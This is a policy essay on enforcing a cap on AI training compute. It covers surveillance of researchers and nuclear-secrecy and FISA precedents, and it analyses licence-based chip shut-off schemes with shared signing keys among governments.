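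The draft agreement would be past this breaking point from the start. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a banned run in 28 hours, so enforcement would depend on registers and informants from the first day. Under the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the two looser plans from 2025, the same cluster would need more than three years. If the compute required fell by two-thirds each year, however, a run started a year later would take 13 months, and one started two years later would take about four. The higher cap would therefore delay the search for smaller clusters by perhaps a year or two.

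Developers could also learn to train one model across many small clusters in different places. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing their permitted size. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, which would extend monitoring to networks everybody uses. Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

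If a dangerous model leaked, it could suddenly create the same problem. A developer might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train it, but other people could run it on a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. After a leak, officials would have to monitor what people did with small clusters, even if nobody was training anything. Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running such a model.

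Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. Legal limits could also restrict monitoring well before technical limits do. A court might forbid officials to search homes or read internet traffic even if those methods still worked.

### Restricting research and watching researchers

A compute cap gives developers a stronger reason to look for better methods. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a related problem with limits based on pretraining loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. He reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories under such a limit would rely more on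 reinforcement learning and use the time to find better ways to train.

Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft would restrict work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on methods for training outside monitored facilities, better AI chips and better ways to make them. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes such as diagnosing disease. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, so giving a university lecture on it could become an offence.

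In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the definition of restricted research immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments approved it. If Congress tied American law to this definition, a project could become illegal without a new vote.

Each country would have a domestic agency enforce the rules. The agency would stay in contact with researchers whose work came close to what the rules prohibit, explain the rules to them and penalise violations. It would also collect reports from people who had made a forbidden discovery by accident. Because the same agency could punish them, these researchers might be discouraged from reporting honestly.

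The draft lists three ways to check that the research has stopped:

- **Interviews.** American and Chinese officials could question people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview.
- **Tracking of employment.** Officials could follow where these people work. The draft's precedent is a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.
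- **Embedded auditors.** The United States and China could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies.

A government that tracked employment would keep tracking people after they changed fields. An engineer who left an AI company to work at a hospital could remain on a government list for the rest of the halt, which might last decades.

The burden depends on how many people officials decide to watch. Scher and colleagues give rough sizes for several groups. The draft does not specify how often interviews would happen, so the last column is based on an assumed four interviews per person and 250 working days a year.

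| Group | Approximate size | Interviews per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 80 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 1,100 |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | 1 million | 16,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | 160,000 for every 10 million people |

An agency of ordinary size could cover the first group, and Scher and colleagues think only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. With a much larger staff, it could probably cover the conference attendees too. Interviewing tens of millions of people would be impractical, so the state would need automated surveillance of their code and messages. As training gets cheaper, more people can run useful experiments, so officials would have reason to monitor the groups further down the table.

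People could evade these checks by moving to a country that refused to cooperate. A government might also refuse to let inspectors see its own classified research, as Barnett points out. The executive could then watch civilian researchers closely while its military worked on the same problems in secret.

Checks on human researchers would matter much less if AI could do the research. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. An enforcer would then need to know what people were asking AI systems to do. That could mean monitoring anyone with access to a capable enough system, including people who had never worked in AI.

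### From watching researchers to watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how far a state might have to go if a catastrophic technology became cheap. He imagines that physicists discovered a way for anyone to build a nuclear bomb from simple materials. In a large population, at least a few people would want to use one, and the police would have to stop them beforehand because arresting them after an attack would be too late.

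Bostrom hypothesises that technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly improves its capacity for preventive policing and global governance. As an illustration, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. It continuously sends video and audio to computers, which alert human officers to anything suspicious. The officers can then question the wearer or send a police unit.

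Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the world is vulnerable in this way. He treats the danger as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but one that other considerations might outweigh. He also warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control everyone else's life.

Cheap AI training would fit his argument only if one person's model could cause a catastrophe and nobody could build adequate defences. If other AI systems could reliably contain the damage, a state would have much less reason to watch every computer.

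In the 2023 debate on an AI pause, one critic argued that an indefinite pause would lead towards Bostrom's surveillance state. The critic relied on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which suggests that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount that cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made hardware ten times more expensive, progress could cancel the increase in about a decade.

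Better algorithms would lower the cost further. Small groups can discover and share them, so stopping them would mean policing what people usually regard as free speech. Countries would also have a strong incentive to cheat on a pause, since AI could make them very rich. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the rewards are much smaller. The critic concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, but admitted considerable uncertainty.

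The brain estimate shows at most what may be possible with much better methods. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none matched people at every kind of thinking. The argument also assumes that hardware keeps improving. A government might slow hardware progress with far less surveillance, because advanced chips depend on a few companies and very complex factories. Algorithmic progress would be harder to slow, since a small group can work on algorithms almost anywhere.

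### What would keep monitoring out of people's homes

Scher and colleagues reject monitoring consumer computers. They doubt that it would work and say it is "certainly not morally desirable". They propose restricting research early instead, so that home computers never become powerful enough to matter.

That requires the restrictions to stop almost all progress. On the draft's figures, a gaming card could complete a dangerous run in two years if the compute requirement fell a hundredfold. To keep the total fall below that for 20 years, the enforcer would have to slow the annual fall from threefold to about 1.26-fold. It would also have to stop hardware from improving, because with a 1.3-fold improvement each year, the same money would buy about 190 times as much computing after 20 years.

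The paper's plan also depends on nobody finding a cheap alternative to current methods. The paper acknowledges that such work might involve only a few researchers with common hardware, whom intelligence agencies could easily miss. The plan would spare most people from surveillance by watching a much smaller group very closely, and it might fail if officials overlooked a few members of that group.

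A temporary limit would require less monitoring. After one year, 16 undeclared H100s would still need eight months for the dangerous run if the compute required fell threefold a year, or about ten weeks at Epoch AI's tenfold rate. A five-year limit would be much riskier without restrictions on research, since the compute required would fall 243-fold even at the slower rate.

Supporters of a short limit have to assume that researchers can solve the most important safety problems in that time, or that governments will have another form of control ready. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might be too short. Barnett argues that nobody knows how to recognise the point at which control becomes impossible, so a government could not wait for a warning.

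Leaders would also have to let the limit expire. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines within a few years. In March 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months, but they never reopened. An AI limit could be especially hard to lift if developers had accumulated chips and better methods in the meantime, because capabilities might jump as soon as training resumed.

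## What nuclear secrecy and counterterrorism surveillance did to courts and legislatures

The United States has already built two large systems of control in the name of survival. After 1945 it controlled nuclear materials and knowledge, and after 2001 its security agencies collected communications in bulk to find terrorists. Both systems moved authority from Congress and the courts to the executive. Legislators and judges later recovered some of it, usually after a leak or a scandal.

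### Information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and nearly every plant that could produce it.

The Act also defined a class of information called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Under ordinary secrecy rules an official has to decide that a document is secret, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret". Someone who disclosed it to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

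Congress wrote these rules in peacetime, after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The shift of authority was lawful and had a good reason behind it, but officials had wide discretion over what the public could read. In 1950 the commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and its agents burned 3,000 copies of *Scientific American*. Around 1970 it told KMS Industries, a private company, that its own ideas about laser fusion were Restricted Data, and let the work continue only under a government contract.

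Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the nuclear programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients without telling most of them what it was. An internal memo from April 1947 ordered staff to keep human experiments secret if publication "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Most of the patients were long dead by 1995, when a committee appointed by President Bill Clinton described the memo and the experiments.

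Congress later loosened state control of the nuclear industry, letting private companies own reactors under licence from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. A joint congressional committee with unusual access also watched the Atomic Energy Commission closely, but the born-secret rule is still law.

### The *Progressive* case

In early 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had read encyclopaedias and technical articles, toured weapons plants with official permission and interviewed scientists, but had never had access to classified documents. When the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the article, the government sued to stop publication.

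The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if Morland had worked it out from public sources. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. American courts almost never stop a publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to block the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

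Much of the argument took place in private. Morland and his editors could not read parts of the case against them because they had refused security clearances, which would have required them to promise silence.

In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

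United States v. Progressive, the 1979 case over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, is a warning about restrictions on AI research. A judge who is told that a paper on training methods could lead to human extinction has little to gain by challenging the government's claim. But the injunction kept Morland's article out of print for only about six months, because other people could work out the same facts.

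### One person's decision

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president order the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". Congress set no conditions on that use, although the Constitution gives it the power to declare war. In September 1948 a National Security Council paper confirmed that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons in a war. Harry Truman mainly wanted to keep the decision away from generals, so the policy took authority from the military as well as from Congress.

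Dwight Eisenhower secretly returned some control of nuclear weapons to the military. From 1957, he authorised certain commanders to use them in an emergency if they could not reach him. The government kept the main documents classified until the 1990s or later, so the public could not debate who could start a nuclear war.

Congress has never limited the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing on the subject in November 2017 was the first in Congress since 1976. Several legislators have introduced bills to require a declaration of war before a president uses nuclear weapons first, but none has passed. Presidents acquired this power because a response to an attack might have to come within minutes, and they kept it after the Cold War ended.

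### What the Church Committee found

In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. Its 1976 report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, covered four decades of domestic surveillance. Among its findings:

- FBI headquarters had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files.
- The CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973.
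- The National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors had obtained millions of private telegrams from three companies.
- The FBI had at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

The FBI also tried to disrupt lawful political groups. Its agents sent Martin Luther King Jr. a recording made with hidden microphones, along with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. The bureau spent over 25 years investigating whether the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation, had communist links, although it had reported in the first year that the group tended to avoid communists.

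Presidents of both parties used the agencies to gather political information. Lyndon Johnson's White House asked the FBI to check its records on the staff of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election. Such requests are probably the best American evidence that security surveillance can contribute to democratic backsliding. But no president used surveillance to stay in office illegally, and Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 when he was about to lose an impeachment vote.

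The committee blamed Congress as well as the executive, and found that it had given the agencies vague mandates and money without asking many questions. For much of this period, legislators had the formal authority to investigate but chose not to use it.

### The 1978 law and its secret court

Presidents had long claimed the power to wiretap for national security without a warrant. Congress ended most of this warrantless wiretapping with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a special court to hear the government's applications. Officials generally have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Both houses of Congress also set up permanent intelligence committees.

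The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 took power from the president, since judges had played no regular part in foreign intelligence surveillance before. But the court it created usually hears only the government's side, and its orders are classified.

Between 1979 and 2012, judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. This count understates their scrutiny, because officials often withdrew or rewrote applications that a judge disliked. When the court counted such changes for three months in 2013, it found substantial ones in about a quarter of cases. It still refuses some requests. In February 2025 it denied a plan for surveillance of the drug trade because the privacy rules were too loose, then approved an amended version in April, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency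 Report* (2026).

### The phone records programme

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk without applying to the FISA court. The executive brought the programme to the court in 2006, and a judge approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Phone companies then sent the NSA daily records of who called whom, when and for how long. The NSA kept these records, which did not include the content of calls, for five years.

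An analyst needed reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism before searching for it. The analyst could then look at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those people in turn. If each person had 75 contacts who were new to the search, the third step alone would cover:

75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

In early 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing new records every day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard the court required. The court had by then supervised the programme for almost three years on the basis of false descriptions. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the court's main privacy safeguard had "never functioned effectively", and he made the NSA seek approval for individual searches until it had fixed the problems.

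In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order that required Verizon to hand over its records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small agency inside the executive branch, then reviewed the programme behind the order. The board's members have access to classified information, but it can only make recommendations.

The board concluded in January 2014, by three votes to two, that the programme was illegal and should end. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation. The majority argued that the call records of almost all Americans could not all be relevant, and that the records were going to the NSA instead of the FBI. They also objected that companies had to hand over records that did not yet exist when the court issued its order.

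The majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a "concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group. The majority thought the FBI would probably have found him anyway.

The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and that the programme could be useful even if it stopped no plots. For example, a search that found nothing could reassure officials that an attacker abroad had no American accomplices.

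A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. In June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the programme that November and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA gave up the narrower replacement programme in 2019, and Section 215 of the Patriot Act expired in 2020. The government lost a major surveillance power and did not recover it, but only after a leak, and the programme ran for 14 years before it ended.

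### FBI searches under Section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect communications from American companies when the targets are foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. The agencies also obtain messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. The FBI can then search these communications for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

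FBI agents have misused these searches. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed searches for people arrested in racial justice protests, for suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The FBI tightened its rules, and in 2024 Congress wrote many of the changes into law and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

The number of searches then fell sharply. The 2022 figure comes from the intelligence agencies' fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the others come from ODNI.

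| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The FBI counts each search term once, however often agents use it, so these figures don't show how many people agents searched for or how many searches they ran. The count can also be too high, because if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics of the law disagree about what the fall in these figures means. ODNI attributes it to technical controls, new policies and greater caution by agents.

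Over the same period, the estimated number of foreign surveillance targets rose 30%, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. The 2024 law restrained one use of the data but allowed another by expanding the definition of foreign intelligence to include international drug trafficking. In the same debate, a proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

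Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it. Collection continues because the court approved another year of surveillance in March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that this approval will expire on 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

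Some legislators want to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, has warned that "it's going to be a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

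### What happened to the oversight board

In early 2025, President Trump fired two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the phone records programme. Only one part-time member, Beth Williams, remained. The board needs three members to issue reports in its own name, as LeBlanc explained in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. He and Felten sued, alleging that the firings would "starve Congress of the information it needs to legislate", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

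Judge Walton, who had disciplined the NSA in 2009, heard the case. In May 2025 he ruled that the firings were illegal because they would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while the government appealed.

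The Supreme Court has since ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. That ruling makes it harder for the two men to win. On 13 November 2026, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the court to protect the board.

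In April 2026, when Williams was its only member, PCLOB published a staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The report supported the Section 702 powers, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, told people not to trust a report from a board whose other members the president had fired. A spokesperson replied that the full board had adopted rules in 2024 that allowed such staff reports.

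The full board also found the core of Section 702 lawful in 2014, so the report's conclusion alone is not evidence of capture. But Congress no longer has a bipartisan panel to check whether the staff are right.

### Four ways that authority moved

Secrecy kept information from people whose job was to supervise the agencies. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden already knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records, but secrecy rules prevented him from correcting the answer in public.

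Congress has a similar problem now. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a FISA judge found serious faults in the tools agencies use to filter searches of Section 702 data. The law required the government to publish the opinion by 13 September, but it was still unpublished in early December, while the government was asking Congress to restore Section 702. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who leads the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for publishing it.

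Courts turned away people who could not prove that the government had watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, five votes to four, because they could not show that interception of their messages was "certainly impending". The government kept secret whether it had intercepted any of them. Four months later, Snowden leaked an order requiring Verizon to give the NSA its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could use the order to show that the NSA had its records. It challenged the phone records programme and won its appeal in 2015.

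Officials and judges reinterpreted a broad statute in secret. Only people with access to classified documents knew that the word "relevant" in Section 215 now covered nearly every phone call in the country. The court approved the programme in 2006 without writing an opinion explaining why it was legal, and did not publish one until after the leak. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, the executive prepared a classified description of the programme for legislators, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to other members. Many of them therefore voted for the renewal without knowing that the programme existed.

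Some emergency powers remained in use long after the emergencies that had justified them. The US government began collecting telegrams as a continuation of wartime censorship and kept doing so for 30 years after the Second World War. In 1973, a Senate committee that Frank Church helped lead found that the United States had been under a declared state of emergency since 1933, with about 470 special powers available to the president.

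Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which ended the old powers and let the two houses cancel a new emergency by majority vote. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, the president has been able to veto such a vote, so in practice cancelling an emergency takes two-thirds of both houses. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

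An expiry date helps only if the executive accepts it. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairs asked the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such an order would let the president continue surveillance that Congress had allowed to lapse.

### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

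In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell described a possible future he called the "garrison state". He expected bombing aircraft to put whole populations in constant danger. Governments would then organise all of society for defence, and "specialists on violence", meaning soldiers and police, would replace businessmen as the most powerful group. Elections would become staged votes of approval, and legislatures would lose their purpose. Lasswell offered this as a picture to test against events and did not claim it was inevitable.

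The economist Robert Higgs made a less extreme argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), that government grows in each crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back. Courts set precedents, new agencies and their clients defend the government's new powers, and people get used to those powers. One of his examples is the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 to control commerce during the First World War and Franklin Roosevelt used to close the banks in 1933.

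The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argued that business interests, a divided political system and Americans' suspicion of government kept the Cold War from turning the United States into Lasswell's garrison state (*In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, 2000). Congress rejected Truman's plan for universal military training. Taxpayers resisted a much larger military budget, and presidents gave up on central planning of industry. The government bought most of its weapons from private contractors instead of making them itself.

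Friedberg is right that the strong form of Lasswell's prediction did not come true. Forty years of nuclear danger did not end elections or put generals in charge, and neither the nuclear programme nor the surveillance programmes led to a coup.

Higgs's ratchet fits much of the record but not all of it. The president still controls nuclear use, the born-secret rule has lasted since 1946, and the number of foreign surveillance targets keeps rising. But bulk collection of phone records ended completely, and the FBI's searches for Americans' data are 94% below their 2022 level. Higgs allows for some retreat after a crisis, so these reversals do not refute him, but they show that the retreat can be large once the public knows what happened.

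The writers may disagree partly because they studied different powers. Friedberg looked mostly at conscription, taxes and control of industry, which voters and companies notice immediately. The target of a secret search sees no effect, so nobody organises against it. A compute limit would involve both kinds of power. Companies would fight an order to close a data centre, but the public might not learn for years that intelligence agencies were reading researchers' messages.

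### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI chips have much in common with fissionable material. Enriching uranium took enormous plants, and training a frontier model takes a large, costly data centre. A state can monitor such sites without monitoring everyone's private communications, and the United States has inspected civilian nuclear plants for decades without much harm to its courts or elections. But officials would have far more chips to track than nuclear plants to inspect.

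Controlling AI would also leave more time for judges. A president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, but even 10,000 hidden chips would need more than a day to complete a training run that the draft agreement bans. Judges can issue warrants within hours, so urgency would rarely be a good reason to bypass them. That reason might be stronger if a dangerous model had already leaked and people could run it immediately.

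The state would take more from private owners than it did in 1946, when the government had built almost the whole American nuclear industry itself. Private companies own most of today's AI data centres, and they have lawyers and lobbyists. A company ordered to shut down would know about the order, so it could go to court without having to prove secret surveillance. Its customers would be in a weaker position, because they might never find out that inspectors had seen their data. If they sued on suspicion, a court might turn them away, as the Supreme Court did in 2013 with plaintiffs who could not show they were being watched.

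The nuclear comparison is weakest for research. Most nuclear weapons research took place in government laboratories, where staff had security clearances and had agreed to keep secrets. AI research is largely civilian, and many researchers publish freely and can test ideas on ordinary hardware. A born-secret rule for AI could make criminals of people who had never dealt with the government, as the nuclear rule nearly did to Morland.

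Secrecy about AI training methods would also be harder to enforce than nuclear secrecy. In 1979 the government could not keep even one article suppressed for a year, and good ideas about AI training occur to many people at about the same time. Officials who kept trying would have to monitor researchers' communications, which would be closer to the phone records programme than to a nuclear inspection. With AI to analyse what they intercepted, they would no longer be limited by how much their staff could read.

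## Chip licences, remote shut-off and government leverage over AI companies

An enforcer would need fewer informants and searches if AI chips could prove how their owners used them, or stop working when someone broke the rules. Engineers have proposed adding a security processor to each chip for this purpose. Depending on who controls it, the processor could spare companies intrusive inspections, or let an official shut down a data centre remotely.

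### How the security processor would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out, so it could record what the chip did and block forbidden work.

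The guarantee processor would use a secret key to sign statements about the chip's work, and anyone could verify the signatures. Thousands of chips could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the code or the data. An operator could also prove that a forbidden training run had not happened by showing that its permitted jobs accounted for all the computing its chips could have done.

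If someone cut into the enclosure, a separate system would erase the secret key. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody could trigger this system remotely.

A chip with a remote off-switch would need regular permission to keep running, because its owner controls its connections and could block a "stop" signal. For example, a government might sign a digital licence that lasted three months. If officials did not renew it, the chip would stop working when the licence expired.

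*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes other designs that use licences. In one, from RAND, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Another would scatter 10,000 tiny licence-checkers across the chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Each checker would use about 40,000 transistors, so together they would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

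### Who could see what, and who could stop whom

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses three ways to use the processor that would give governments very different amounts of power.

With **verification only**, a company would use its chips to prove a claim to the government without revealing the work behind it. The company would know what it was disclosing and could refuse, for instance if it thought the demand was illegal. Nobody could use the chips to stop a computation, but the government could still fine or prosecute the company under ordinary law.

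Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would not make it much easier for governments to abuse their power. They are probably right about coercion, but they also acknowledge that the chips could make reporting requirements easier to meet. Lawmakers might be more willing to demand a record of every job in every data centre if chips produced it automatically than if companies had to compile it by hand.

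With a **shared ruleset**, chips would block forbidden work themselves. They might block the training of any model above a certain size unless it passed safety tests. The same rules would apply to everyone, and officials would not have to see anybody's work. In theory, officials would not even need to know who owned the chips, but Aarne and Petrie expect they would still have to track and inspect some chips to catch tampering.

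Whoever could change the ruleset would have great power over all users at once. They could target a company indirectly, even though the rules could not name it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. A similar rule could target a company with an unusual product.

With discretionary licences, an authority could renew one user's licence and refuse another's. Officials could use this power to disable smuggled chips, or chips that a government claimed to have lost. They could also use it against a newspaper, an opposition party or an AI company that had criticised the president.

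An enforcer would have a practical reason to want this discretion. A chip cannot detect whether someone looking for weaknesses in software intends to fix or exploit them. A fixed rule would therefore miss some dangerous uses, and officials would want to judge individual users. Officials would then need to know more about those users and would have more power over them.

Location checks would give officials less discretion. A chip could stop working if its signals showed it was too far from a trusted server. The server's owner would decide where chips could run, but could not single out a user if the signals were anonymous.

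### What several signatures would prevent

Aarne and Petrie propose dividing control among several states. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each hold a signing key. If there are *n* keys and a chip requires *k* signatures, the number of refusals needed to block something is:

*n* − *k* + 1

With three keys, this gives:

| What needs signatures | Signatures required | Refusals that block it | Effect |
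|---|---|---|---|
| A rule change | All 3 | 1 | Any one government can veto a new rule |
| A chip's licence | Any 1 | 3 | All three must refuse before the chip stops |
| A chip's licence | Any 2 | 2 | Two governments together can stop the chip |
| A chip's licence | All 3 | 1 | Any one government can stop the chip |

Requiring all three governments to sign protects users from new restrictions, but the same rule would be dangerous for licences. A US president or a Chinese leader, acting alone, could disable an American company's chips by refusing to sign its licence.

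Aarne and Petrie would have each version of the rules expire after perhaps three months, so that owners had to install updates. If the governments could not agree on a new version in time, every chip would lock. A government with a veto over the rules could therefore threaten the whole industry by refusing to sign.

To prevent this, they suggest letting some of the governments extend the existing rules. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, two governments could still coerce the third by threatening to withhold their signatures. If it needed only one, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie think tamper-proof signing devices that won't sign conflicting versions might prevent this, but nobody has worked out the details.

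Under the any-one rule for licences, a company that broke the treaty could keep its chips running if one of the three governments was willing to license them. Each government could also license its own military's chips. The rule would protect users from a hostile government, but it would make the off-switch nearly useless against a violation that any key-holding government supported.

### Protection from one's own government

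If the White House wanted to stop an American AI company whose chips would accept a licence from any of the three governments, Beijing or Brussels could keep the chips running by issuing a licence. But the US government could still seize the chips, cut off their electricity or jail the company's owner. Congress could also make it a crime to install a foreign licence.

Foreign governments might not reliably protect the company. China could demand the company's secrets in return for a signature. The three governments could also trade favours, each refusing licences to the others' domestic critics.

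The any-one rule would still make a shutdown more visible to judges and journalists. Withholding a licence might take only one official with a signing key. If foreign signatures made that useless, the executive would have to use another method, such as seizing the data centre. A seizure requires sending agents, who usually need a warrant, and employees can talk to reporters.

A company using the chips would be most vulnerable to a shut-off if only its home government could sign the chip licences. In the United States, a federal licence for a continuing activity generally stays valid while an agency considers a timely renewal request. A chip would still stop working when its own licence expired unless its designers had built in the same grace period, so a company could have a legal right to operate but no working chips. A judge could order the agency to sign a new chip licence, but the order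 would help only if the official holding the signing key obeyed it.

Aarne and Petrie mainly consider dividing keys among states. Dividing them within a state would probably do more to protect users from their own government. If a court had a key and any one signature was enough, a judge could renew a licence without the executive's cooperation. The executive could still seize the chips, but it would be openly defying a court.

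### Other limits on the chips

A **guaranteed baseline** would let every chip do some work even without a licence. Small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything, and larger ones could run models that authorities had permanently approved. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. A newspaper could keep using an approved model after the government refused to renew its licence.

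The baseline would be hard to build, and Petrie and colleagues note that nobody could reliably fix mistakes in it later. It would also conflict with the enforcer's task, because a cluster that was harmless when engineers set the baseline might become dangerous as training came to need less compute. An enforcer would therefore want a small baseline, which would leave users with less protection.

Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open so that anyone could examine the checks and look for hidden controls. Suspicion would be reasonable, since people have long speculated that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Two rival countries could also each supply a processor, with the chip locking if the processors gave different results. An open design would let users see which checks a chip performed, but not why an official had refused a licence.

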